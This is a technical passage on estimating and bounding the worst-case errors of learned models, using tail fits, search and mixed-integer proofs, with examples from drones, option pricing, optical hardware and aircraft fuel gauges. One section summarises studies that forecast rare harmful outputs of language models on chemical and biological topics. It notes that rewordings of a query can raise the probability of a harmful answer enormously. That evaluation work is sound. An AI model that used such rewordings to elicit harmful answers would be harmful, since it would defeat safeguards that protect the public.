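3. Check the fit. Plot the observed excesses against those the fitted curve predicts, and repeat the fit at several thresholds. If γ changes steadily as the threshold rises, the approximation has not yet settled.
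4. Multiply the share of errors above u by the fitted formula to get an exceedance probability, or calculate the endpoint if γ is negative. Refit the curve to many resampled versions of the data to get an interval for either number.

The confidence interval for the shape γ matters because the estimate relies on the few errors in the tail. For shapes near zero, the standard error of γ is about (1 + γ)/√k, where k is the number of errors above the threshold. With the drone's 30 scores above 0.30, an estimated shape of zero has a 95% interval of about ±0.36. The table compares three shapes within that interval. For each shape, the scale is chosen to put 10% of flights above 0.30 and one in 300 above 0.40, so all three curves agree closely with the data.

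| Shape γ | Highest possible score | Flights scoring above 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.47 | None |
| 0 | No limit | 1 in 9,000 |
| 0.25 | No limit | 1 in 1,800 |

The controller tolerates errors up to 0.50, so the tail's shape determines whether to expect no failures in 10,000 flights, about one, or about five. Raising the threshold to leave ten scores would widen the interval for the shape to ±0.6. Lowering it to include 150 would narrow the interval to ±0.16, but that is half of all flights, too many to treat as a tail. Getting within ±0.1 at the original threshold would take about 3,800 flights.

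Another version of the method uses the largest error in each of many batches. These maxima approximately follow a *generalized extreme value distribution*, which has the same shape parameter. Knuth and colleagues (2022) used this distribution to find a margin for a network that predicts how far a robot's motion may depart from the learned model. Besides the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, they require γ to be negative. For a simulated quadrotor, 100,000 validation points gave a margin of 0.0075 at 99% confidence. The safety of a plan depended on five such estimates, which reduced the overall confidence to about 95%.

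The sign of γ helped reveal unboundedness. Noise had made the slopes of the model error unbounded, and their γ was positive, at 0.62 for the simulated quadrotor, 0.33 for the real one and 0.16 for the wheeled robot.

### Mispriced options

Junike and Oesting tested a tail fit on a neural network that prices American put options, which the holder may exercise at any time before a deadline. They trained the network, which had three hidden layers of 300 neurons, on 100,000 contracts priced by a binomial tree, a slower method. They then drew 100 independent test sets of 100,000 contracts each, fitted a tail to the errors in each set, and compared the results with the error frequencies across all ten million contracts.

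They chose an estimator that always gives a negative shape, because standard methods often give a positive one even when the error is bounded. First, they estimate the endpoint. With k errors above the threshold u, their formula is equivalent to

estimated x* = M + (u − A),

where A is a weighted average of the k errors just below the threshold. If the drone's 30 scores just below 0.30 had a weighted average of 0.28, the estimated endpoint would be 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.42. The shape is then the average, over the k errors above u, of the logarithm of (x* − e)/(x* − u). Each error is closer to x* than u is, so every logarithm is negative.

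The formula is consistent with the theory for a bounded error, but it gives a finite endpoint even for data from a distribution with no upper limit, which removes the diagnostic that alerted Knuth and colleagues. The estimate also changes one-for-one with M, which varies greatly between test sets.

Junike and Oesting used the 270 largest errors in each test set, which put the threshold at about a third of a US cent. They estimated the probability of an error above this threshold as 0.26%, plus or minus 0.03 percentage points, and the true figure was 0.25%. This agreement is little evidence of how well the method extrapolates, because the estimate at the threshold is essentially a count of 270 errors out of 100,000, or 0.27%. Random variation in such a count would by itself produce a range of about ±0.03 points.

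The estimated mean excess is better evidence for the fit. It was 0.03 cents, almost identical to the mean in the pooled data, so a contract that the network misprices by more than 0.33 cents is wrong by 0.36 cents on average. But the mean excess alone doesn't determine the largest possible error, which would be 0.45 cents with a shape of −1/3 and 0.66 cents with a shape of −0.1.

Above the threshold, the estimated probabilities stayed close to the true ones down to about 0.01%. For rarer errors they became unreliable, which Junike and Oesting attribute to uncertainty about the endpoint. In a test set of 100,000, about ten errors lie beyond the 0.01% level, so the reliable range ended before the largest observed error. Within that range the fit describes the frequency of large errors well, but the experiment does not support using it past M. Conditions were also favourable, with independent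 tests, essentially noise-free prices and only five inputs.

The simpler alternative that Junike and Oesting tried is Markov's inequality, which limits the probability of a large error using the average of its m-th power:

P(e > x) ≤ (average of e^m)/x^m.

They applied the Markov limit with m = 2 to the mean squared error from the earlier option-pricing study, which reported no maximum error. The limit on the probability of an error of 0.0033 dollars or more is 0.15%, or up to 1,500 contracts in a million mispriced by at least that much. On their own network, the Markov limits were far above the true probabilities, although fourth powers gave closer limits than squares.

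Markov's inequality holds for any distribution and any x, so in principle it is safer than a fitted tail. But it requires the true average, and a test can miss the errors that contribute most to that average. Suppose the drone's error is usually 0.2 but is 2 on 0.2% of flights. A test with none of those flights would give an average fourth power of 0.0016, but the true value is about 0.034. Higher powers tighten the limit but make it depend more on rare errors.

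### Rare outputs from language models

Developers of language models have a similar problem, because they test a model on perhaps a thousand queries and users then send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts how bad the worst query in a large deployment will be from a small test. Its equivalent of the error is the *elicitation probability*, the probability that a given query makes the model produce a specified unwanted output. This probability can be small but positive even if the model refuses every time a tester tries the query.

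Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Although p cannot exceed 1, the score has no upper limit, so a shape parameter of zero is possible. They assume it is zero, which means that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

For example, suppose that the top 1% of queries have probabilities above 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have probabilities above 10⁻⁴. Making the share ten times smaller multiplied the exponent by two thirds, from −6 to −4. If this pattern continues, the top 0.01% have probabilities above about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, and the top 0.001% have probabilities above about 10^(−1.8), or 1.7%.

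Jones and colleagues' main experiment tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models on 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 generated queries per topic. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The tail method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Fitting a normal distribution to all the scores gave an average error of 2.4 orders, a factor of about 250. That method underestimated the highest probability in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the tail method. With 1,000 queries, the tail method's error fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders.

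The tail forecasts were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, so most were useful as rough warnings. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 orders describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the probability of at least one unwanted output when the model answers each query once. They extrapolated from 1,000 queries to 500,000, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. For these large deployments they drew repeatedly from the same 100,000 queries, so the results do not test whether the line continues to even rarer queries. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

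These forecasts go much further beyond the data than the reliable estimates for options did, partly because much larger errors are acceptable. A developer can still learn that a failure is likely at scale from a forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten, but a drone team choosing between limits of 0.40 and 0.50 couldn't use a forecast that inaccurate.

Most of the experiments used the probability of one fixed sentence, which misses other wordings of the same harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. With 1,000 samples per query, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 samples of the original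 model.

They then used 30% of 7,725 queries to predict the worst probability among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This is a modest extrapolation, because the second set is little more than twice as large as the first. The queries consisted of 25 rewordings of each of 309 originals. If the rewordings were split at random, almost every original had versions in both parts, so the result is only weak evidence about how accurate the predictions would be for queries on new subjects.

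Their other results show how much a small change to a query can increase the risk. For one harmful query to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about five in a trillion. For the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings, it was 0.15%, about 300 million times higher, which the original query's score would not have suggested.

### Faults that leave no trace in the tail

A tail fit may give no warning of the drone's rare fault, the combination of load and descent that 299 flights would more likely than not miss. Suppose the fault produces an error of 2 m/s². If the test missed it, the team would fit a tail only to scores from normal operation, find that the fit passes every check, and estimate an endpoint of 0.42.

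The theorem still holds, but it describes thresholds close to the largest possible error, which here is 2. At any threshold above 0.42, all the exceedances would come from the fault, and the team has no data in that range. A tail fit assumes that whatever causes the largest errors in the sample also causes the largest errors in use, and the team cannot confirm this from the sample. Combining data from several sources can hide the same problem. If errors in strong wind have a longer tail, six such flights among 299 will hardly affect the fit.

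A change in conditions affects exceedance probabilities and endpoints differently. If strong wind becomes ten times as common, the probability of scoring above 0.50 could rise as much as tenfold, but the true endpoint stays the same because the same conditions are possible. The estimated endpoint may still be too low, since it came from a sample with little strong wind. Conditions that never occurred in the test can also raise the true endpoint. Jones and colleagues did not study such changes, and they note that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

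A 2018 dispute over the robustness of image classifiers concerned hidden faults. Tiny changes to an image can make a classifier give the wrong answer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed a score called CLEVER, which estimates the smallest change that can cause such an error. If the correct class leads another by 2 points and the lead can fall by at most 4 points per unit of distance, no change smaller than 0.5 units can reverse the order. The lead is easy to calculate, but it is hard to find the maximum rate at which it can fall near the image.

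CLEVER estimates the steepest slope from batch maxima, much as Knuth and colleagues estimated their Lipschitz constants. Weng and colleagues took 500 batches of 1,024 random points near each image, fitted a distribution to the largest slope in each batch, and used the distribution's endpoint as their estimate of the steepest possible slope. The fit passed a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for nearly all images.

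The score is meant to be smaller than any change that fools the classifier. But for up to 25% of images on the network Inception-v3, it was larger than a change that a known attack had already found. In those cases the estimated slope must have been too low, even though the fits had almost always passed their checks. On two other large networks, this happened for at most 4% of images. Weng and colleagues pointed out that the score exceeded the attack's result by only a fairly small amount.

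Goodfellow objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives as a counterexample a classifier whose input first passes through a staircase function that rounds it to one of 255 levels per unit. The staircase is flat except at the jumps, so the slope at a random point is almost always zero. CLEVER therefore rates the classifier as highly robust, although it is about as easy to fool as it was without the staircase.

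The theory behind CLEVER excludes jumps, so Goodfellow replaced them with very steep ramps. If a model has a single input and the ramps take up a billionth of each step, there is a 99.95% chance that all 512,000 of CLEVER's random points miss the ramps, where the slope is a billion times that of the function without the staircase. Goodfellow added that rounding inside a computer can accidentally have a similar effect, and that CLEVER would give no warning.

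Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that the score is for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can calculate slopes as if the staircase passed the input through unchanged. They tried this on a 121-layer network with two kinds of rounding (coarser colours and JPEG compression). For randomly chosen wrong classes, the average score was 0.36 without rounding and 0.26 and 0.28 with it, so rounding no longer made the network look more robust. They concluded that this remedied Goodfellow's concerns.

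It does so for a staircase that the designer knows about, and Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knows about the problem might be able to remove it. The reply does not help with a steep region that a network learned in training, because nobody knows where that region is. So Goodfellow's general point still holds, and it applies equally to an endpoint fitted to a learned model's errors.

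### Safety factors

A common shortcut is to multiply the largest test error by a safety factor, such as 1.25 or 2, and treat the result as the worst case. This also extrapolates, but without a stated model. A factor of 1.25 raises the drone's largest test error from 0.40 to 0.50, exactly the limit the controller tolerates. Whether that factor is large enough depends on the shape of the error distribution's tail.

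The next table gives the factor needed to reach the endpoint for several negative shapes. As before, 10% of flights score above 0.30 and one in 300 above 0.40. The last column gives the number of inputs that would produce each shape if the error had a single smooth peak and the tests were spread evenly.

| Shape γ | Endpoint | Factor needed | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.42 | 1.06 | 4 |
| −0.25 | 0.47 | 1.19 | 8 |
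| −0.1 | 0.65 | 1.62 | 20 |
| −0.05 | 0.94 | 2.35 | 40 |

A factor of 1.25 is therefore large enough only if the shape parameter is about −0.2 or lower. The 30 largest scores are too few to tell whether it is −0.2 or −0.05, and at −0.05 even a factor of 2 is too small. A factor that was large enough for a model with a few inputs may also be too small for one with many.

Fixed factors don't adjust for the number of tests either, so the same factor gives less protection after fewer tests. Suppose the shape is zero. After 30 flights, the typical maximum is about 0.33, and one flight in 500 exceeds 1.25 times that. After 299 flights, one flight in 9,000 exceeds 1.25 times the typical maximum, and after 2,990 flights, about one in 160,000 does.

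It is better to derive the factor from something the team knows about the system. In the coverage example, a limit on the error's rate of change gave a bound of 0.55, or a factor of 1.375. Anyone can check the limit and the coverage gap used to calculate that bound. Without this kind of knowledge, the team could not tell that it needs a factor of 5 to cover the drone's rare fault, which has an error of 2.

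## Searching for larger errors and proving upper bounds

Search and proof both provide new information about the untested cases, whereas a safety factor or a fitted tail raises the bound above M without any. A *search* looks for cases with errors larger than M, and the largest error it finds becomes the new lower bound on the true worst-case error E. A *proof* establishes a limit that no error in the operating domain can exceed. In the coverage example, an assumed rate of change gave an upper limit of 0.55 m/s² for the drone. If a search then found a flight with an error of 0.47 m/s², E would lie between 0.47 and 0.55 m/s².

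### Methods of search

Unlike random testing, a search uses earlier results to pick the next case. The main methods differ in what the engineer must provide.

*Gradient ascent* starts from one case, calculates the direction in which the error rises fastest, takes a step that way and repeats. If a step leaves the operating domain, the algorithm returns to the nearest point inside. The method can work with few evaluations, but it needs the slope of the error with respect to every input. An engineer can calculate this slope for a neural network, and for a simulator if its code supports differentiation. For a real drone, the team would have to estimate the slope by changing one input at a time, so with three inputs each step would take four flights.

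*Evolutionary search* needs only the errors. It keeps a population of cases, creates new ones by varying or combining them, and retains those with the largest errors. Differential evolution, for example, takes the difference between two cases and adds a multiple of it to a third. CMA-ES draws new cases from a normal distribution, which it gradually shifts and stretches towards the cases with large errors. These methods can work on a rough error surface, but they often need thousands of evaluations.

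*Corner testing* sets every input to one end of its permitted range. It works well when the error grows steadily towards the limits, but it misses a maximum inside the domain. Eight inputs have 256 corners and 32 inputs have 4.3 billion, so with many inputs the engineer can test only some of them. Coordinate ascent is an alternative that starts at one corner, switches one input at a time to its other limit, and keeps each change that increases the error.

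*Adaptive stress testing* is designed for failures that develop over time, such as collisions. At each step of a simulation, an algorithm chooses disturbances, like a gust or a sensor error. It is rewarded for bringing the system closer to failure and penalized for choosing improbable disturbances, so it searches for the most likely path to failure. The engineer must supply a simulator that accepts chosen disturbances, a measure of how close the system is to failure, and a probability for each disturbance. If the probabilities are wrong, the reported path may not be the most likely one.

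Searching on real hardware can be very slow. Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error*, used 16,256 evaluations to search each of their simulated models. At ten flights a day, the drone team would need more than four years for that many flights. A team can instead search in a simulator and then fly the worst cases it finds. Only the errors measured in flight can raise the lower bound on E, because the simulator may be wrong about those cases.

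### Searched cases and the sample-size formulas

Searched cases cannot count towards N in the formula for independent tests, because the algorithm chose them in response to earlier errors. Suppose the drone team adds 1,000 search flights to its 299 random ones. Counting all 1,299 as random would reduce the limit on the exceedance probability from 1% to 0.23%, but the limit stays at 1% because most of the search flights may have been in one small part of the domain.

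The team can still use the largest error the search found, 0.47, as its bound, and the 1% limit for 0.40 then also applies to 0.47. But if the team retrains the model on the cases from the search, it needs to test the retrained model on new random flights.

A search that finds nothing above M does not prove that M is the worst case. The earlier model, for example, has an error of 0.10 except in a spike 0.04 wide. Gradient ascent finds the spike only if it starts inside it, because the slope is zero elsewhere. If the model's one input ranges from 0 to 1, eight random starts would have a 28% chance of finding the spike. If the model had six such inputs and the spike were 0.04 wide in each, the chance would be about one in 30 million. Gradient ascent would fail for the same reason on the staircase function that Goodfellow used against the CLEVER score.

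In one version of Roy and colleagues' simulator, the gradient with respect to a sideways shift of an optical part was exactly zero when the shift was zero. Gradient ascent starting from perfect alignment therefore could not move the part, which is partly why the search produced perfectly aligned devices. To avoid this problem, they started the search slightly off centre in their main experiments.

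A successful search needs no such caution, because a measured error above 0.50 disproves the controller's assumption however the team chose the flight.

### Searching for the worst hardware

Roy and colleagues compared search with random testing on neural networks that predict physical fields, such as the pressure in a flow. Part of each network runs on simulated optical hardware, which computes with light. A manufactured device never matches its design exactly. For example, a mask may sit a fraction of a pixel out of place, or light may leak between neighbouring pixels. The simulation includes 32 such deviations, eight in each of four layers, and a device is within specification if every deviation is within its tolerance.

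The study covers 120 models, with five random starts for each combination of four tasks and six training methods. The tasks are flow through a porous material, a two-dimensional fluid flow, flow in a cavity with a moving lid, and flow in a heat exchanger. For each model, Roy and colleagues drew 1,000 devices at random, giving every value within a tolerance the same probability. They then used gradient ascent, differential evolution, CMA-ES and corner tests to search for a device on which the model's error was larger.

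Each device's error is an average over many test inputs, so the search was for the worst hardware, not the worst input. The search used 64 of the inputs to select a device, and Roy and colleagues compared devices on the rest. In the comparisons with 200 and 1,000 random devices, the random maximum was the largest error measured on those remaining inputs, which gave random testing an advantage.

| Devices in the comparison | Models | Searched error divided by the comparison error |
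|---|---|---|
| 200 random | 120 | 1.08–3.10 |
| 1,000 random | 120 | 1.06–2.71 |
| 16,256 random | 24 | 1.21–2.26 |
| 16,256 evenly spread (Sobol' points) | 24 | 1.19–2.16 |
| 16,256 random corners | 24 | 1.00–1.90 |
| 100,000 random | 4 | 1.45–2.12 |

In every model, search found a larger error than any of the 1,000 random devices had. The median ratio of the error found by search to the largest random error was 1.79 for 200 random devices and 1.63 for 1,000. In the closest case, the device found by search had an error of 0.541%, and the worst of 200 random devices had an error of 0.500%.

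In the comparisons with 16,256 devices, random testing used as many evaluations as the search, so the search did not find larger errors just by testing more devices. Random corners came within 10% of the searched error in 8 of 24 models, which makes them a useful first check when no slopes are available. But on four of the heat-exchanger models, the searched error was at least 1.5 times the error at the worst corner found.

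In all four models tested, none of 100,000 random devices reached the error found by the search. The probability that a random device reaches that error is therefore at most 0.0037%, at 95% confidence. On the inputs used for the search, the worst random device had only 47% to 68% of that error.

These samples also provide a test of tail fitting. Roy and colleagues fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest 1% of the 100,000 errors. The fits predicted the largest error among 100,000 devices to within about 6%. On two tasks, however, the fitted endpoint, which is the largest error possible under the fit, was below an error the search had already found. The endpoint was 21.6% on the two-dimensional fluid flow, where the search had found an error of 26.2%, and 2.06% on the cavity flow, where it had found one of 2.54%. For the other two tasks, the fits implied that it would take at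 least 20 billion random devices to reach the error the search had found.

### Why random tests fall short with many inputs

Roy and colleagues offer a simple calculation to explain the gap. Suppose that the error is the sum of a constant and D separate contributions, each of which varies evenly between −g and g:

1. The worst device has all D contributions at g, which puts its error D·g above the average.
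2. The standard deviation of one contribution is g/√3, so that of the sum is g·√(D/3).
3. If the sum is roughly Gaussian, the largest of N random errors is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average.

Dividing the first excess by the last gives

D·g / [g·√(D/3)·√(2 ln N)] = √(3D/(2 ln N)).

With 32 deviations, the worst device's error is about 3.0 times as far above the average as the largest error among 200 random devices, and 2.6 times as far as the largest among 1,000. With a million random devices, the factor would still be about 1.9. Random testing falls short because the worst case requires all 32 deviations to be harmful at once, and the largest error found depends on the number of tests only through its logarithm.

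Roy and colleagues use this calculation only to build intuition. The observed factors reached 5.4, so the real error surfaces are not simple sums. Extrapolating linearly from the slopes near the design values also failed to predict the worst case, giving estimates between 0.27 and 1.79 times the error found by search.

In the examples Roy and colleagues examined on three of the four tasks, the device with the largest error found by the search had almost perfect alignment and the least leakage between pixels that the tolerances allowed. Most of the networks had trained on randomly imperfect hardware and may have adapted to the blur typical of that training, although the experiment does not isolate that cause. An engineer who tested only the most blurred and misaligned devices would have missed these errors.

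A team can also use the searched devices for training. Of the six training methods Roy and colleagues tested, extra training on a mixture of random and searched devices gave the lowest searched error for every task and random start. On average, searched errors were 13% to 44% lower, depending on the task, than after extra training on random devices alone. The mixed training also took more computation, which may explain part of the benefit.

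### Models that passed a nuclear safety test

For the heat exchanger, Roy and colleagues also considered the average pressure over a cross-section and a measure of the flow speed within it, two quantities that an engineer might use. They had to search for the worst device separately for each quantity. In 6 of 30 models, the device with the worst error over the whole field had a smaller error in average pressure than the worst random device.

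For both quantities in all 39 heat-exchanger models, the targeted search found a larger error than any of 1,000 random devices produced. Nine of these models ran on a more detailed simulation of the optical hardware. Before the search, Roy and colleagues had set three error thresholds, the lowest being 1% of the mean pressure, or about 62 pascals. At that threshold, eleven models passed Wilks's test, which takes the largest error from 59 random devices, and their errors on all 1,000 random devices were also below the threshold. But for each of these eleven models, the search found a device within specification with an error above the threshold.

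The results are consistent with Wilks's formula, which limits the error for 95% of devices and allows the rest to exceed the threshold. Five other models passed the test at a 5% threshold with largest errors of 4.51% to 4.92%, but the search found errors of 6.42% to 6.87%. For each of those models, between 1 and 8 of the 1,000 random devices also had errors above 5%, so a larger random test would have revealed the problem. For the eleven models tested at the 1% threshold, none of the 1,000 random devices had an error above the threshold.

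The count of eleven depends on the threshold, which Roy and colleagues chose for illustration. The errors are also averages over operating conditions, so a device with an average error below 1% could still exceed 1% in some conditions.

### When the gap narrowed or vanished

Every simulated device also has small random flaws in its individual pixels. In the main comparison, all devices had the same set of flaws, so only the 32 deviations differed. Roy and colleagues then took the deviations found by the search and averaged their error over 20 new sets of flaws, with detection noise included. They compared this average with the largest error from 200 random devices, each with its own flaws.

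In 116 of the 120 models, the searched deviations still gave an error at least as large as the random maximum. In the other four, all cavity-flow models trained on searched devices, the error was smaller, as low as 0.67 times the random maximum. Changing the set of flaws changed these models' errors by about as much as the search had raised them, so the search had partly found deviations that were bad for one particular set. A second search, which maximized the average error over eight sets of flaws, also fell below the random maximum in the same four models. This comparison is hard on the search because it compares an average with a maximum.

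The gap also depends on whether the deviations are independent. When all four layers had to share the same eight deviations, the error found by search was only 1.07 to 1.44 times the largest error among 200 random devices. On two of the three tasks, the search found a device about as bad as before, but the worst random device came closer to it.

Suppose that a large error requires two kinds of deviation to be in the worst tenth of their ranges in all four layers. If the eight values are independent, one device in 100 million meets this condition. If all four layers share the same two values, one in 100 does. Parts from one production batch may have similar deviations, so a real factory could produce bad devices much more often than the 0.0037% limit. That limit applies only when deviations are drawn independently and evenly across the tolerances, and Roy and colleagues say that drawing them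 this way is not a model of manufacturing.

The exact ratios also may not carry over to other systems. Nobody built or measured a device, and the tolerances are representative values, not those of a particular product. On the cavity flow, much of the error found by the search was a uniform shift in pressure, which has no physical effect in a closed cavity. With that shift removed, the ratio of the error found by the search to the worst error among 200 random devices was 1.07 to 2.15 instead of 1.08 to 3.10. The true worst-case errors may be larger than those reported, because two of the search methods were still finding larger errors when they stopped.

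A manufacturer who will accept a few bad devices in a large batch can reasonably ignore an error this rare, provided that the sampling matches production. Roy and colleagues argue, however, that a finished device is at one fixed point within its tolerances, and that this point is unknown rather than random. If a specification guarantees that every device within tolerance will work, the worst permitted device matters however rarely it occurs. The same applies to a controller whose safety proof requires that the error never exceed a limit.

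### How an upper bound can be proved

A proof covers the whole domain in one calculation. It requires a formula for the true function or, if none is available, an *enclosure*, which is a pair of lower and upper functions that the true function is certain to lie between.

For example, let the true function be x² and the model be g(x) = x, for inputs between 0 and 1. The error, x − x², is largest at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Suppose an engineer has to bound the error without solving for this maximum.

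*Interval arithmetic* replaces each number with a range. If x is between 0 and 1, so is x², and their difference is between −1 and 1. This bounds the error at 1, four times the true worst case. The bound is loose because the calculation allows x and x² to vary separately. Dividing the domain into ten equal parts and repeating the calculation in each lowers the bound to 0.35, and 100 parts lower it to 0.26. With many inputs, the number of parts needed soon becomes impractical.

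Bounding x² with straight lines gives a tighter enclosure. The curve never falls below any of its tangents, including 0 (the tangent at x = 0) and 2x − 1 (the tangent at x = 1). The error is therefore at most x − max(0, 2x − 1), which has a maximum of 0.5. Adding the tangent at x = 0.5, which is x − 0.25, lowers the bound to 0.25, the exact maximum error.

*Mixed-integer programming* finds the maximum of such expressions when some of the variables are switches that must be 0 or 1. It suits neural networks built from ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let s be the input to a unit, t its output, and b the switch. If s always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, four inequalities describe the unit exactly:

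t ≥ 0, t ≥ s, t ≤ u·b, t ≤ s − l·(1 − b).

The second and fourth inequalities force t to equal s when b is 1, and the first and third force t to be zero when b is 0. The engineer writes every unit in this form, adds the true function or its enclosure, and uses the solver to find the largest difference between the two outputs.

With 100 units, there are about 10³⁰ combinations of switches, too many to try. The solver instead lets the switches take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives an upper limit on the error. It then fixes some switches at 0 or 1, recalculates the limit, and discards any group of combinations whose limit is below the largest error found so far. Finding a large error early can therefore speed up the proof. In *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* (Sidrane, Katz and colleagues, 2022), giving the solver the largest error from random sampling produced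 a speedup of up to 16%.

### A controller with a proved error below its tolerance

Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, applied this method to a power converter, a circuit that changes one voltage into another. A robust MPC controller sets the *duty cycle*, the fraction of time a switch in the circuit is on, and can withstand any disturbance of the duty cycle up to 0.1. Schwan and colleagues used 5,000 examples to train a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units to imitate this controller.

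Both functions have an exact mixed-integer form, because the network consists of ReLU units and the solution to the MPC controller's quadratic optimization problem satisfies linear equations and inequalities with one binary variable for each constraint. The solver found that the two controllers never differ by more than 0.073 in any state from which the MPC controller has a permitted plan. This is below the threshold of 0.1, so the network keeps the circuit within its limits and brings it close to its target, where a simple linear controller takes over.

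Unlike a largest test error, the 0.073 bound holds for every state, including those between the 5,000 examples. But the proof assumes that the linear equations for the circuit are correct. The approximation error also uses up most of the tolerance, leaving only 0.027 for disturbances in the real circuit.

Schwan and colleagues tested another network, which imitates an MPC controller without a built-in tolerance. Its worst-case error was 0.24, at zero current and 6.79 volts, close to the upper limit of 7 volts. They still proved that the circuit was stable by showing directly that the controller's predicted cost falls at every step. A controller with a large worst-case error can therefore still be safe if the error occurs where the system can tolerate it.

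The main obstacle is computing time, which grew exponentially with the number of layers and of units per layer. It does not depend directly on the number of state variables, which is an advantage over methods that fill the domain with tests. For comparison, Schwan and colleagues note that Hertneck and colleagues needed roughly 500 hours to validate a controller for a problem of similar size and obtained only a 99% probability of success.

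### A fuel gauge with errors that sampling missed

Sidrane and colleagues used the same kind of program to check a neural network that estimates the mass of fuel in an aircraft's tank from nine pressure readings and three measurements of acceleration. The true function maps the fuel mass and the aircraft's attitude to the sensor readings, so the program starts with a possible state of the aircraft, calculates the readings, feeds them to the network and compares the network's estimate with the original mass.

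The equations for the readings contain sines, cosines and products of variables, which a mixed-integer program cannot represent exactly. Sidrane and colleagues enclosed them between straight-line pieces. This gives an upper bound on the network's error, which may be too high if the enclosure is loose.

For each range of fuel mass, they compared the bound with the largest error from 63,000 random samples. The proved bound was much higher. To find out why, they ran the states the solver had identified as the worst through the original equations. The errors there were close to the proved bound, so the enclosure had added little to it. Most of the difference arose because random sampling had missed the worst cases.

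A simpler example supports this explanation. Sidrane and colleagues also checked a network that estimates a robot's position in a room from its distance to two beacons. That problem has two position variables and two sources of noise, and the sampled maximum was close to the proved bound. The fuel gauge has four state variables and twelve sources of noise, so random samples rarely combine the worst values of all of them.

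The bound depends on two conditions. The sensor noise is Gaussian and therefore unbounded, so Sidrane and colleagues considered only noise within three standard deviations for each of the twelve readings. All twelve are within that range 96.81% of the time, and the proof does not cover the other 3.19%. They also assumed that the fuel heights in their tables, which were calculated from a computer model of the tank, were correct. If they are wrong, the gauge's error in a real aircraft could exceed the bound.

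The tables divided the problem into 7,488 parts, and checking them took about an hour and a half on 148 processor cores. The network has only 108 hidden units. According to Sidrane and colleagues, the method cannot scale to the largest modern networks, which have more than a million parameters.

### A bound that was useless at full size

Roy and colleagues also tried to prove an upper bound. They used a *Taylor model*, which approximates a function by a polynomial around one point and adds an interval that contains the remaining error. They calculated the bound for two of their porous-flow models, on ten inputs each. They shrank all 32 tolerances together to see how large a range the method could handle.

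| Size of the tolerances, relative to full size | Proved bound divided by the largest error found |
|---|---|
| 0.5% or less | 1.01–1.09 |
| 1% | 2.03–2.46 |
| 3% | 127–160 |
| 100% | about 600 million to 850 million |

On very small ranges, the largest error found by search was close to the proven upper bound, so the worst case there is known almost exactly. Over the full range, the bound is correct but too loose to be useful. Dividing the full range into parts small enough for a tight bound would require 200 intervals for each deviation, or about 4 × 10⁷³ parts in all.

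The experiment does not separate growth caused by the hardware's real behaviour from growth caused by the method. Each approximation adds a margin, and the approximations in one layer feed into the next, so even a moderate overestimate can grow rapidly. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. When Roy and colleagues added an allowance for rounding, the bound at 0.1% of the full tolerances was already 1.72 to 2.02 times the largest error found.

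For these models at full size, the lower bound from search is therefore the only useful information about the worst-case error. An engineer who needs a usable upper bound would have to narrow the tolerances, simplify the model or find a proof method that gives a tighter bound.

### Systems without a known formula

The exact formula for a real drone's acceleration is unknown, and flight data alone cannot bound the model's error at untested states. Any upper bound therefore requires an assumption about the true acceleration function.

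The team could assume that a detailed simulator is nearly correct. If they prove that the learned model is always within 0.05 of the simulator, and assume that the simulator is always within 0.40 of the real drone, the triangle inequality bounds the model's total error at 0.45. They would still have to justify the 0.40, since the largest difference between the simulator and the drone in test flights is again only a lower bound on the worst case. Alternatively, they could assume the smoothness condition behind M + L·h.

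A third possibility is to assume that the output never falls when an input rises. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe, 2021) uses this assumption to train neural networks that never underestimate the true function. The method is meant for quantities such as an autonomous vehicle's braking distance, where an underestimate could be deadly.

Suppose a vehicle takes 40 m to stop from 20 m/s and 60 m from 25 m/s, in tests without measurement error. If the stopping distance never falls as speed rises, it must be between 40 and 60 m at every speed in between. A model that predicts 47 m at 22 m/s is then wrong by at most 13 m. This bound doesn't depend on how fast the distance changes with speed, so it holds even if the distance jumps.

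With several inputs, the upper limit at any point is the smallest result among the tests whose inputs are all at least as high. Gauffriau and colleagues first build a set of these limits, using smaller cells where the function changes quickly, and then train the network to stay above them. The number of cells can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method suits functions with only a few inputs. It also fails if raising an input can lower the output. For example, if a vehicle's brakes worked better once warm, the braking distance could fall as speed rises over part of the range, and the true distance could lie outside the calculated limits.

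## Correcting the bound for changed operating conditions

A proved limit on every error in the operating domain stays valid when some conditions become more common, but a limit on how often errors exceed a bound may no longer hold. The team can correct the bound if it knows before deployment how the mix of conditions will change, or at least by how much. In the hypothetical drone example, strong wind occurs on 2% of test flights but will occur on 20% of flights in operation.

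### Testing again or bounding each condition

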